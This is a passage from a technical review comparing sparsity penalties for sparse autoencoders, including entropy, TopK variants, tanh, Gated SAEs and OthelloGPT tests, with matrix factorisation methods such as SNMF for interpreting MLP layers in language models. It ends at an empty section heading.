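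The loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error. One is an entropy computed from each latent's p in a batch of 512 inputs. The other sums the sizes of the covariances between latents, which pushes them to be uncorrelated. Without this second term, the sum of the latents' separate entropies could be far above their joint entropy. Cho and colleagues give both terms a weight of 10⁻⁷ and leave out the entropy term for the first quarter of training.

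The paper defines the entropy of a latent as −p log₂ p. The standard entropy of an on/off variable also includes a term for when it is off, −(1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Fraction of inputs on | Entropy as printed | Standard entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.066 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 10% | 0.332 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.137 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Neither version penalises a latent that is always on. The standard entropy pushes a latent that is on more than half the time towards being always on, and the printed version does the same above about 37%. The entropy term therefore suppresses only latents below these thresholds, although the stated aim is to suppress latents that are on too often.

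The formula may be a misprint. To test their estimates, Cho and colleagues made synthetic vectors by summing r directions, each included at random half the time, so the true entropy is r bits. The printed formula would give r/2 if each direction had one latent, yet they report estimates close to r. Either their code includes the missing part, or the autoencoder used two latents for each direction, one for its presence and one for its absence. The estimates were clearly too high when they turned off the entropy and covariance terms together, but this test doesn't isolate the entropy term's effect.

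The batch size also limits how well the penalty can measure rare latents. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will appear in only about 5% of batches of 512 tokens. When it is active once in a batch, its estimated frequency is 1/512, so the entropy formula gives 9 bits of surprise instead of the correct 13.3. Any latent much rarer than one in 512 gets the same 9 bits per activation. For rare latents, the entropy penalty is therefore nearly a fixed amount per activation, like an L0 penalty.

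For the main experiment, Cho and colleagues used about 8.2 million hidden-state vectors from Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and they also tested one layer of the 3B version. The vectors come from between the blocks, not from the neurons inside an MLP layer. To score a latent, they had a GPT-4.1 model describe what five of its tokens had in common, then judge whether the description fitted up to eight others. The table gives results with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. A latent counts as interpretable if its score is above zero.

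| Layer | Interpretable latents, Binary Autoencoder | Interpretable latents, TopK SAE | Mean score, Binary Autoencoder | Mean score, TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,249 | 2,614 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,370 | 2,389 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 3,882 | 2,540 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,963 | 1,900 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 5,956 | 2,286 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

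The Binary Autoencoder found the largest number of interpretable latents of any method in four of the five layers, but its mean score was below the TopK SAE's in all five. The threshold for calling a latent interpretable is lenient, since only one of eight tokens has to fit, but this doesn't fully explain the larger count. In layer 11, for example, the scores of all active latents add up to about 1,970 for the Binary Autoencoder and 1,500 for the TopK SAE.

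Cho and colleagues attribute the lower mean to complex features that are hard to describe in words, and show that their method has the highest mean once they remove its low-scoring latents. But they didn't remove the low-scoring latents of the other methods, so the comparison is unfair.

Single bits may explain much of the higher count. One bit can't express how strongly a feature is present, so a feature that varies in strength may need several latents. A variant combines groups of bits into one number before decoding, so each latent can vary in strength. With three bits per latent in layer 11, the reconstruction error fell by about a third and the mean score rose to 0.391, but the number of interpretable latents dropped from 3,882 to 2,170, fewer than the TopK SAE's 2,540. None of the experiments on a language model removes only the entropy term, so its effect can't be separated from the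 effects of the single bits and the covariance term.

Even an exact measure of code length could be lower for latents that mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues show this using L0 as the code length. They assume that concepts are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that an SAE either keeps each one in its own latent or omits it. The squared error plus L0 then equals the average number of concepts present, whichever concepts the SAE keeps. Suppose two concepts are present together on 10% of inputs and absent otherwise. This total is then 0.2, but a single latent for their sum gives no error and an average L0 of 0.1, which halves it. Entropy is also lower for the merged latent, as it was for the strongly correlated features earlier.

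### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

All of these penalties act on a decomposition of the network and leave the network itself unchanged. Researchers have also added entropy to the network's own training loss, to make the network interpretable from the start. Their results apply to the newly trained network and don't explain how an existing language model works.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built entropy into the training loss in *KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. An ordinary network multiplies each signal by a learned weight and then applies a fixed function such as ReLU. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, instead learns a separate curve for every connection, and its neurons only add up the results. If few connections remain after training, a person can try to recognise the curves as familiar functions.

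To remove the other connections, Liu and colleagues measure the size of each one by its average absolute output over the data. They penalise both the total size in each layer (L1) and the entropy S of the connections' shares of that total:

loss = prediction error + λ(μ₁ Σ L1 + μ₂ Σ S)

The loss sums both the L1 term and the entropy term S over the layers. L1 shrinks a layer's activity overall, while S concentrates what is left in a few connections. The KAN paper reports that L1 alone was not enough to make the networks sparse. S is calculated from each connection's share of the layer's average activity over the data, so it is a form of usage entropy, but here training minimises it. Minimising it in an SAE would produce dead latents, but in a KAN dead connections are the goal because the next step is to prune them.

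In one demonstration, the network learned exp(sin(πx) + y²) from examples. It started with two inputs, five hidden neurons, one output and 15 connections. After training and pruning, one hidden neuron and three connections remained, and the connections' curves matched a sine, a square and an exponential. This is a favourable case because the data came from a formula that a small KAN can represent exactly.

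Later work was less encouraging about KANs as general replacements for ordinary networks. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two with the same number of parameters or operations. KANs were better at representing formulas, but ordinary networks did better on other machine-learning tasks, including vision, language and audio.

The size of a connection's output is also a poor guide to its importance, because later layers may ignore a large output. *KAN 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a score that works backwards from the network's output to estimate how much each connection contributes to it. Minimizing the entropy of shares based on size alone can concentrate a layer's activity in connections that have little effect on the network's output.

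### Entropy-based logic networks

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, used entropy to limit how many inputs a classifier relies on. The inputs are concepts that people have already named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, with values between 0 and 1. For each class, the first layer adds up the absolute weights attached to each concept and converts the totals into shares, α, that sum to one. It then multiplies every concept by its share, after scaling the shares so that the largest is 1. The loss is

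loss = classification error + λ Σ H(α)

where the sum runs over the classes. Low entropy means that a class depends on only a few concepts. After training, the researchers discard concepts with low shares, round the rest to true or false, and list the combinations for which the network predicts the class. The list becomes a logical formula, such as "red wing and not long beak".

In tests on four datasets (intensive-care patients, political systems, handwritten digits and birds), the method was more accurate than other interpretable models, such as decision trees, and about as accurate as ordinary neural networks.

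These shares are set per class rather than per input, so every bird of one species has the same short list of concepts. If two concepts always occur together, the entropy is lowest when the network uses only one of them, and which one it uses may depend on how training started. The formula would then predict the class correctly but omit an equally relevant concept. The method also can't find features that nobody has named, and finding those is the main thing researchers want from decomposing an MLP layer.

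## Which sparsity penalties have given more interpretable features in tests?

Adding a penalty to TopK SAEs has produced the clearest gains in interpretability, in tests on images. On language models, several alternatives to L1 gave a better balance between reconstruction and sparsity, but none made the latents clearly easier to understand, and one made them much harder to understand.

Reconstruction, sparsity, how well latents distinguish meanings, and the effect on the network's predictions need separate measurements. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists them as four different endpoints and notes that reducing shrinkage doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions.

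### Adding a penalty to TopK

TopK was supposed to make a penalty unnecessary. Gao and colleagues also credit it with making latents more monosemantic, because it sets weak activations to zero. But the reconstruction depends only on the k activations that TopK keeps, so training does little to limit the discarded ones, even when they are almost as large as the ones it keeps. In June 2026, Jacquier and colleagues tested two penalties on the activations before the selection, the L1/L2 ratio and off-support L1. Off-support L1 is the sum of the activations outside the top k, so for activations of (4, 3, 2, 1) and k = 2, it is 2 + 1 = 3.

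TopK sets the 2 and the 1 to zero anyway, but lowering them still changes the SAE because a latent uses the same encoder weights for every input. If training lowers a latent's activation on inputs where it narrowly misses the top k, the latent also becomes less likely to reach the top k on other inputs that match it only loosely.

Both penalties skip any latent that no input in the batch selects, because the reconstruction error gives such a latent no gradient to oppose the penalty's push towards zero. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this exemption, the number of dead latents in one setup rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. An entropy penalty on the same activations would probably need the exemption too.

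The SAEs decomposed embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole image, from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a ViT trained on labelled photos). The tests did not cover text or MLP layers. The main measure was a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. The table gives the mean score over all latents at k = 64.

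| Vision model and images | TopK alone | With off-support L1 | With L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

Off-support L1 raised the score in all 18 setups, which used k values of 32, 64 and 128. The ratio raised it in 16 and made almost no difference in the other two.

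Lowering k also raises the score, but in five of the six rows, off-support L1 at k = 64 scored higher than plain TopK at k = 32. For CLIP on ImageNet, halving k raised the score to 0.498 but cut the explained variance from 82.4% to 77.5%. Adding the penalty instead raised the score to 0.505 and left the explained variance at 82.4%.

In all 18 setups, the ratio gave the best reconstruction, but off-support L1 gave higher monosemanticity.

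The score measures similarity in the same embedding space that the SAE decomposes, so it may be high for images that cluster tightly there even if a person wouldn't see what they have in common. Jacquier and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight λ to maximise this score, although they used separate images for this.

Jacquier and colleagues also checked interpretability against human labels by computing each latent's class purity, the share of its activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. For CLIP at k = 64, mean purity rose from 0.150 to 0.207 with off-support L1 and to 0.164 with the ratio. But purity depends heavily on how often a latent fires. The 50,000 validation images include about 50 per class, and at k = 64 the average latent is active on about 391 images, so a latent that fires at the average rate can't have a purity above 0.13. A mean of 0.207 is possible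 only if many latents fire less often than average. Some of the gain could come from making a few latents fire more often and the rest less often. Jacquier and colleagues count dead latents but don't report how often the others fire.

They also looked at the images that activated each latent, including those that activated it only weakly. With off-support L1, even the images with the weakest activations often showed the latent's main concept, whereas with plain TopK the images became less coherent as activations weakened. To avoid picking flattering examples, they chose most of the latents by ranks fixed in advance, but those ranks ran from 150 to 350 out of 8,192, so the pictures show only latents from the best 5%.

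The ratio had advantages that the monosemanticity score doesn't measure. When the researchers kept fewer activations than the SAE had used in training, reconstruction worsened less with the ratio than with plain TopK, while off-support L1 made no difference. They then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict an image's class from its strongest activations. For CLIP at k = 64, every version reached about 82% accuracy with enough activations. The SAE trained with the ratio needed fewer activations to reach this, and its accuracy averaged about 72.5% when the probe used from 1 to 32 activations. It beat plain TopK on this average in all nine setups tested.

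A person who reads only the ten strongest latents for an image would thus learn more from the ratio's code, even though each latent is less consistent than with off-support L1. This fits how the ratio works, since it concentrates each input's code but does not directly penalize a latent for changing meaning across inputs.

### Selectivity across a batch

Dooms and Gauderis had used the same ratio in October 2025, but applied it to the columns of the code to make each latent selective. Their bilinear autoencoder computes a latent by multiplying two weighted sums of the entries of the activation vector x, (l·x)(r·x). It reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in x instead of x itself. It has no ReLU or TopK to set weak latents to exactly zero, so sparsity has to come from the penalty. The penalty is the density, or one minus Hoyer's measure, of each latent over the n tokens in a batch,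 summed over all latents.

The autoencoders had 16,384 latents and were trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error, but higher weights did increase it.

The penalty made latents much more selective, but the codes remained far from sparse. With batches of 16,384 tokens, a latent with a density of 0.6 is effectively active on about 36% of them, and one with a density of 0.2 on about 4%. These percentages are lower than the densities because the formula gives a vector with k active entries out of n a score of up to (√k − 1)/(√n − 1), which is larger than the maximum of k/n stated in the paper. If all 16,384 latents were at 4%, each token would have roughly 700 effective latents, compared with 50 in the TopK SAE that Dooms and Gauderis trained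 as a baseline.

Dooms and Gauderis did not score the latents for interpretability or compare their meanings at different penalty weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the latents became more interpretable. They inspected about 50 groups of interacting latents and published the most interesting, such as one that arranges the first digits of years in a circle. They also show the first four latents without selecting them. One of these responds both to words like "world" and "global" and to words like "believe" and "think".

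### Penalties that spare strong activations

An earlier line of work tried to get rid of shrinkage by making the penalty level off for strong activations. In February 2024, Anthropic described SAEs trained with a penalty of this kind, summed over the latents:

(A/B) tanh(Bz)

The tanh function rises from 0 and flattens at 1. A sets how hard the penalty pushes near zero, and B sets how soon it levels off. With A = B = 1, the push on a barely active latent is 1, the same as under L1, but only 0.01 on a latent at strength 3. Anthropic's researchers had suspected that shrinkage partly explained why their SAEs preserved less of an MLP layer's effect on the model's predictions than they had hoped.

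The tanh penalty gave a better combination of L0 and preserved predictions than L1, often by a wide margin, but its latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced the problem to latents that fire very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They varied A and B over a wide range and tried several changes to the SAE's design, but couldn't fix the problem and dropped the approach. Their note describes the loss of interpretability in words and gives no scores for it.

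One possible reason is that a penalty that levels off penalises common, strong latents only lightly. A latent that activates at strength 5 on a fifth of all tokens adds an average of 1 per token to an L1 penalty, but only 0.2 to a tanh penalty. Anthropic considered a similar explanation, that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. The simplest version of that explanation implies that a heavy enough tanh penalty would eliminate the frequent latents, which did not happen.

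Another researcher tried a different approximation of L0 on the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. The penalty for each latent was z/(z + ε), where z is the latent's activation and ε = 0.2, so an activation of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.5 and an activation of 20 gives 0.99. The loss also penalised latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, to prevent them from becoming permanently inactive.

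Three of the five SAEs had a lower L0 and reconstruction error than an existing SAE trained with L1 on the same layer, although the training setups differed slightly. One had a 6% lower L0 and a 30% lower error. Both new terms seem to have helped. Replacing z/(z + ε) with L1 roughly doubled L0 and left the error similar. Without the term for rare latents, at least half of the latents died, and the error was several times higher.

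One of the SAEs here also had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 version had none. Several of the seven tracked a token's position in the text and another responded to short prepositions, but the researcher thought some were probably partly polysemantic. Nobody systematically compared how interpretable the two kinds of SAE were.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) reports that, on handwritten digits, a log penalty produced a clear gap in size between active and inactive latents, while L1 left a continuous range of sizes. The gap makes it easier to tell which latents an input uses, but it doesn't show that those latents are interpretable.

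### Gated SAEs

It is also possible to remove shrinkage and keep L1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that an encoder has two jobs: deciding which latents are active and estimating their strengths. L1 helps with the first and distorts the second. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

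g = W_g(x − b) + c_g

m = ReLU(W_m(x − b) + c_m)

s = m where g > 0, and 0 elsewhere

The vector g opens or closes each latent's gate, and m sets its strength if the gate is open. L1 applies only to the positive part of g:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

The last term is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_g, which uses ReLU(g) as the code. Without it, the gates would learn nothing about the input, because a gate that is either open or closed passes no gradient back to g. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so it doesn't change the decoder's directions. To save parameters, W_m is W_g rescaled by one factor per latent.

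Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model and at several points inside Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They compared these with ordinary L1 SAEs, whose dictionaries were 50% larger to make up for the Gated SAEs' extra computation. The Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a similar effect on the model's predictions, and they did not shrink their reconstructions as the L1 SAEs did.

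In one of the few blinded comparisons in this area, raters scored 342 latents from the two larger models as not interpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Latents from gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average. The interval around this difference, labelled 90% in the text and 95% in a figure caption, ran from 0 to 0.26, and a test for an advantage gave p = 0.06. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, and they judged a latent mainly by its strongest activations, where polysemantic latents tend to look most interpretable.

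Halving L0 therefore improved interpretability only slightly, if at all. But it didn't make the latents less interpretable, whereas the tanh penalty did. This may be because L1 still acts on the gates, so it penalizes latents with strong gate signals.

### Frequent latents

Later designs again spared strong activations. JumpReLU SAEs set an activation to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for each latent, and they penalise L0 using an approximate gradient. They reconstruct at least as well as TopK SAEs. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both have more latents than Gated SAEs that fire on over 10% of tokens, and in JumpReLU SAEs these latents tend to be less interpretable. One of the developers wrote in the comments under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* that replacing L0 with L1 had worsened the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. The developer guessed that this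 change would solve the problem of frequent latents, but the team hadn't checked.

Very few latents fire this often, fewer than 80 (under 0.06%) in a JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000 latents. But if 79 latents each fire on 10% of tokens, an average token activates about eight of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this makes the usual practice of averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents misleading, because a few frequent latents that are hard to interpret barely affect the average.

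Frequent latents may not be a fault of the SAE, however. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs whose two latents point in opposite directions and never fire together. Each pair could represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, because a single ReLU latent can only represent one sign. The paper also reports that SAEs with different random starting values recover the same subspace of frequent latents but not the same individual latents. We would expect this if the network uses those dimensions densely, with no preferred axes, as with the Gaussian features earlier.

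If so, a penalty that splits frequent latents into rarer ones could raise interpretability scores while describing the network less accurately, as a reader objected in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The objection applies to most of the tests in this section, because they measure how clear the latents are, not whether the network uses them.

### Five methods on OthelloGPT

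Testing on board games partly avoids this problem, because we know some of what the network represents. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves from the record of a game. Linear probes had already shown that its activations encode whether each square is empty, holds the player's own piece or holds an opponent's, which makes 180 combinations of square and state.

One researcher trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 3 and counted how many of the 180 combinations had a latent that tracked them with an AUROC above 0.9. This means the latent has a more than 90% chance of being higher on a random board with the property than on one without it. The table lists the best SAE for each sparsity method, and the method is the only intended difference between them.

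| Sparsity method | Combinations tracked | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | not given |
| L1 | 29 | not given |
| Smoothed L0 | 38 | 7.9% |
| L1²/L2² | 21 | 7.7% |
| L1 on all but the k largest | 28 | 12.3% |
| TopK | 34 | 13.2% |
| Leaky TopK | 45 | 13.2% |
| TopK with k chosen for each input | 43 | 18.5% |

Smoothed L0 replaces the jump from inactive to active with an S-shaped curve. Leaky TopK shrinks activations outside the top k instead of setting them to zero. It left no dead latents, compared with 15% for plain TopK.

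Reconstruction quality again poorly predicted how many combinations an SAE tracked. The SAE with the least unexplained variance tracked the fewest of any sparsity method, and the one with the most unexplained variance tracked the second most. Smoothed L0 also did well, even though about a third of its activations were above 1, so its codes were hardly sparse.

The fifth row tests essentially the same off-support L1 penalty that Jacquier and colleagues later tested, but in an SAE without TopK, where it did no better than ordinary L1. Without TopK, small activations outside the top k still contribute to the reconstruction, so training may favor keeping them.

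These counts are rough. An earlier run by a different researcher with the same L1 weight found 33 combinations instead of 29, so differences of four or five could be chance. The researcher who ran these tests tuned each method by hand on a limited number of SAEs and didn't regard the results as strong evidence against L1. The counts also leave out latents that track something real but more complicated, such as a line of white pieces.

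### Entropy and its closest relatives

The table below compares how these penalties act on a code of (4, 3, 2, 1). A positive number means the penalty pushes the activation down, and a negative number means it pushes the activation up. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each penalty has its own weight in the loss.

| Penalty | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
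| Off-support L1, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, A = B = 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.420 |
| z/(z + 0.2) | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.139 |
| L1/L2 ratio | −0.061 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Per-input entropy | −0.036 | −0.008 | 0.033 | 0.102 |

Only the L1/L2 ratio closely resembles entropy. The Hoyer penalty of Dooms and Gauderis has the same form, but it is computed over columns, so it can't substitute for per-input entropy. The tanh penalty, z/(z + ε) and off-support L1 behave only partly like entropy, in that they push weak latents down and have little or no effect on strong ones. A Gated SAE resembles entropy even less because it applies plain L1 to the gates.

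The evidence on the ratio is mixed. In TopK SAEs on images, it raised monosemanticity, but on average only about half as much as off-support L1 did. On OthelloGPT, the squared ratio did worse than L1. One difference between the tests is that TopK removes weak latents by itself, while on OthelloGPT the penalty had to produce all of the sparsity. There, the squared ratio left about a quarter of the activations above zero.

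Entropy might do better than the ratio at this, because it pushes harder on very weak activations. If we add a latent at 0.01 to the code above, entropy pushes it about 5.5 times as hard as the latent at 1, compared with 1.5 times for the ratio. Entropy should therefore remove more of the weak activations, which off-support L1 also does. However, frequent latents could be a serious problem for entropy, because it makes strong latents stronger, while the tanh penalty only spared them.

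No published test appears to compare SAEs that were trained on the same activations and differ only in using entropy rather than L1 or TopK. The Binary Autoencoder of Cho and colleagues comes closest, but it also reduced latents to single bits and penalised covariance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses entropy only as a measurement after training. It argues for keeping L1 in the loss because L1, unlike other norms, lets activations be interpreted as shares of a limited budget.

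A fair comparison would match the SAEs on reconstruction error and have blinded raters judge examples from the whole range of each latent's activations. It would also sample latents in proportion to how often they fire, since a uniform sample of a few hundred would probably include none of the frequent ones.

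## How do matrix factorisations of MLP layers compare with sparse autoencoders?

In small tests, matrix factorisation has found directions that are about as interpretable as those from sparse autoencoders, and sometimes better for steering a model's output. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on a large scale with the same data and dictionary size.

All of these methods approximate A as a product SD, where S is the code and D is the dictionary. They differ in the constraints they place on S and D, and in how they compute the code for a new input.

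### What each method requires

PCA requires directions to be at right angles to each other, and ICA looks for latents that are as independent as possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires all entries of S and D to be non-negative. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) requires this only of the code, so directions can have entries of either sign. An SAE limits the number of active latents, and its ReLU usually keeps their strengths non-negative.

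Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two rare, independent and equally strong features. One feature's direction lies along the first neuron's axis, at 0 degrees, and the other's is at 60 degrees. The table shows what each method could return with two latents.

| Method | Requirement | Possible directions | Most latents for n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions at right angles | 30° and 120° | n |
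| ICA | independent latents | 0° and 60° | n |
| NMF | S and D non-negative | 0° and anything from 60° to 90° | no limit |
| SNMF | S non-negative | any pair less than 180° apart with both features between them | no limit |
| SAE | few active latents | 0° and 60° | no limit |

Only ICA and the SAE are guaranteed to recover the two features. PCA returns the direction midway between them and another at right angles to it. However, no other dictionary with the same number of latents gives a lower squared reconstruction error than PCA.

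Requiring non-negative strengths rules out some factorisations but can still leave more than one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists NMF's uniqueness guarantees as an advantage. These guarantees rely on assumptions, such as that each latent appears nearly alone in at least one input. Both features meet that condition here, but the two neuron axes fit the data just as well, so uniqueness must also depend on the dictionary.

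NMF also can't represent negative activations. ReLU never outputs negative values, but the activation functions in many current models can, so work on language models has mostly used SNMF.

Standard PCA and ICA can't have more latents than neurons. The other three methods can, but requiring non-negative strengths then rules out very little. The three colours at 120 degrees can rebuild every vector in the plane with non-negative strengths, and so can any other three directions that surround the origin. In n dimensions, n + 1 such directions are enough. To find features in superposition, SNMF would therefore need a further rule, such as a limit on the number of active latents.

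### SNMF on MLP neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied SNMF directly to the neuron activations of MLP layers. With inputs as rows, as before, the objective is to minimise ‖A − SD‖² with no negative entries in S. The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates:

D ← (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹ SᵀA

S ← S ⊙ √( ([ADᵀ]₊ + S[DDᵀ]₋) / ([ADᵀ]₋ + S[DDᵀ]₊) )

The first update is ordinary least squares, with a small constant λ to keep the inverse stable. The second multiplies each strength by its own factor. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and ⊙, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. The factors are never negative, so the strengths cannot become negative.

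For a single latent with a direction of length 1 and a correct strength of 3, the second update turns a strength of s into √(3s). Starting from 1, the strength goes to 1.73, 2.28 and 2.62, and approaches 3. It doesn't shrink below the correct value because the objective doesn't penalise strengths.

A third step makes each direction sparse by keeping the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons, so each latent is a weighted group of about 143 of them. For GPT-2 Small, whose layers have 3,072 neurons, the researchers kept 5%, or about 154.

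SNMF limits the number of neurons in each latent, while an SAE limits the number of latents active on each token. Some of SNMF's latents will have zero strength on a given token, but SNMF doesn't control how many, and Shafran and colleagues don't report the L0 or entropy of these strengths. A person can therefore trace each latent to a short list of neurons, but might have to read many latents to understand one token.

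Shafran and colleagues used a dataset of only 200 sentences. They took 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with descriptions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They factorised the activations for these sentences into 100, 200, 300 or 400 latents, in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They could read the inputs on which each latent was strongest directly from S, and GPT-4o-mini used those inputs to label the latent.

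### Detecting concepts

To test a label, the researchers generated five sentences that fit it and five neutral ones. For every token, they computed the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the token's activation vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They then averaged the highest values from each sentence within each group. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages, so a latent that responds equally to both groups scores zero.

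More than three quarters of SNMF latents scored above zero. With 100 latents, the average score in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. If the scores use natural logarithms, sentences that fit the label typically scored about 20 times as high as neutral ones in the first layer but only 1.6 times as high in the last. Using more latents usually improved the scores but worsened them in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

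Shafran and colleagues compared these latents with two kinds of SAE. The first kind came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections of large SAEs. SNMF's scores were generally similar or better. However, these SAEs decompose the MLP layer's output, after W_V, while SNMF decomposes the activations of its neurons. The SAE labels also came from Neuronpedia rather than from the prompt used to label SNMF's latents.

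For the second kind, the researchers trained 252 SAEs of their own, some with TopK and some with L1, on the same neurons and the same 200 sentences. Each had 100 latents. SNMF outperformed them, but the researchers found it hard to avoid both dense codes and dead latents in the SAEs with so little data. The result shows that SNMF works better on a very small dataset, but not which method would work better on a large one.

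The score may be biased towards SNMF. Average similarities of 0.4 and 0.02 give the same ratio as 0.2 and 0.01, so a direction can score well just by being almost unrelated to neutral text. This may be more likely for a direction that involves only 1% of the neurons. The score also doesn't take the encoder into account. An SAE latent's direction might have some similarity to the activation vectors for neutral sentences even if the latent is exactly zero on all of them because its input never gets above zero.

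### Steering

A latent may detect a concept without influencing what the model writes. To test for this influence, Shafran and colleagues had the models continue the opening "I think that" while amplifying one latent at a time. They sampled eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs of the direction, or 112 per latent. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the labelled concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these two ratings for the best combination of strength and sign, and it is zero if either rating is zero.

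The supervised baseline, difference-in-means, starts with a concept that someone has already named. It averages the activations on 72 sentences that express the concept and subtracts the average on 72 neutral sentences. SNMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat the supervised baseline.

SNMF scored higher than the alternatives, but all the methods had low absolute scores and usually failed at the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, SNMF averaged 0.10 out of 2 in the first layer and 0.45 in the best layer.

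The choice of latents may also have helped SNMF. Its 100 latents came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the 100 for the public SAEs were drawn at random from dictionaries made to cover ordinary text. Many latents in those dictionaries are probably hard to express in a continuation of "I think that". In later layers, the researchers labelled each latent from the words that its direction made more or less likely, then tested whether amplifying the direction produced the words it promotes. The scores for those layers are therefore partly circular for every method.

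The experiments do give some evidence about sparsity in the dictionary. The researchers varied the share of neurons that each latent keeps in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Neurons kept | Detection, layer 0 | Detection, layer 12 | Detection, layer 25 | Steering, layer 16 | Steering, layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 | 0.81 | 1.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 2.60 | 0.89 | 1.75 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 1.03 | 1.98 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

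They conclude that 1% is best for both tasks. For steering, 1% did have the highest average in all five layers, though the margins were small compared with the variation between latents. But for detection, 10% had the highest average in four of the six layers. Smaller groups of neurons may therefore work better for steering, but not consistently for detection.

### How neuron groups combine

SNMF's latents for related concepts share neurons. In a dataset of sentences about time, the latents for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the other days. PCA couldn't return seven such directions, because its directions must be at right angles to each other, which rules out a strong common part.

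To test whether these groups affect the output, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the score that a model computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits of all seven days, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. So one group of neurons seems to promote days of the week in general, while smaller groups select the specific day.

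They looked for broader concepts by applying SNMF to its own dictionary, factorising 400 directions into 200, then 100, then 50. At each step, every direction became a non-negative combination of fewer, more general ones. Latents for specific days merged into latents for the weekend or the middle of the week, then into a single latent for days of the week. In other data, latents for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming. This is the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs, where several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

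Some merging is inevitable as a dictionary shrinks, so the researchers also checked whether the broad latents affect the model in the expected way. They took the ten tokens that each narrow latent promoted most and counted how many were among the 50 that its broad latent promoted most. The average overlap was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly paired latents.

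They regard this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the layer and isn't an artefact of SNMF. I think the evidence is weaker, because the factorisation builds narrow directions out of broad ones, which guarantees some overlap in their effects. Random pairs don't have this connection, so merging unrelated latents in the same way would have been a harder comparison. The weekday experiment is more convincing, because the method doesn't require the neurons exclusive to Sunday to suppress Monday.

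### PCA and ICA on language models

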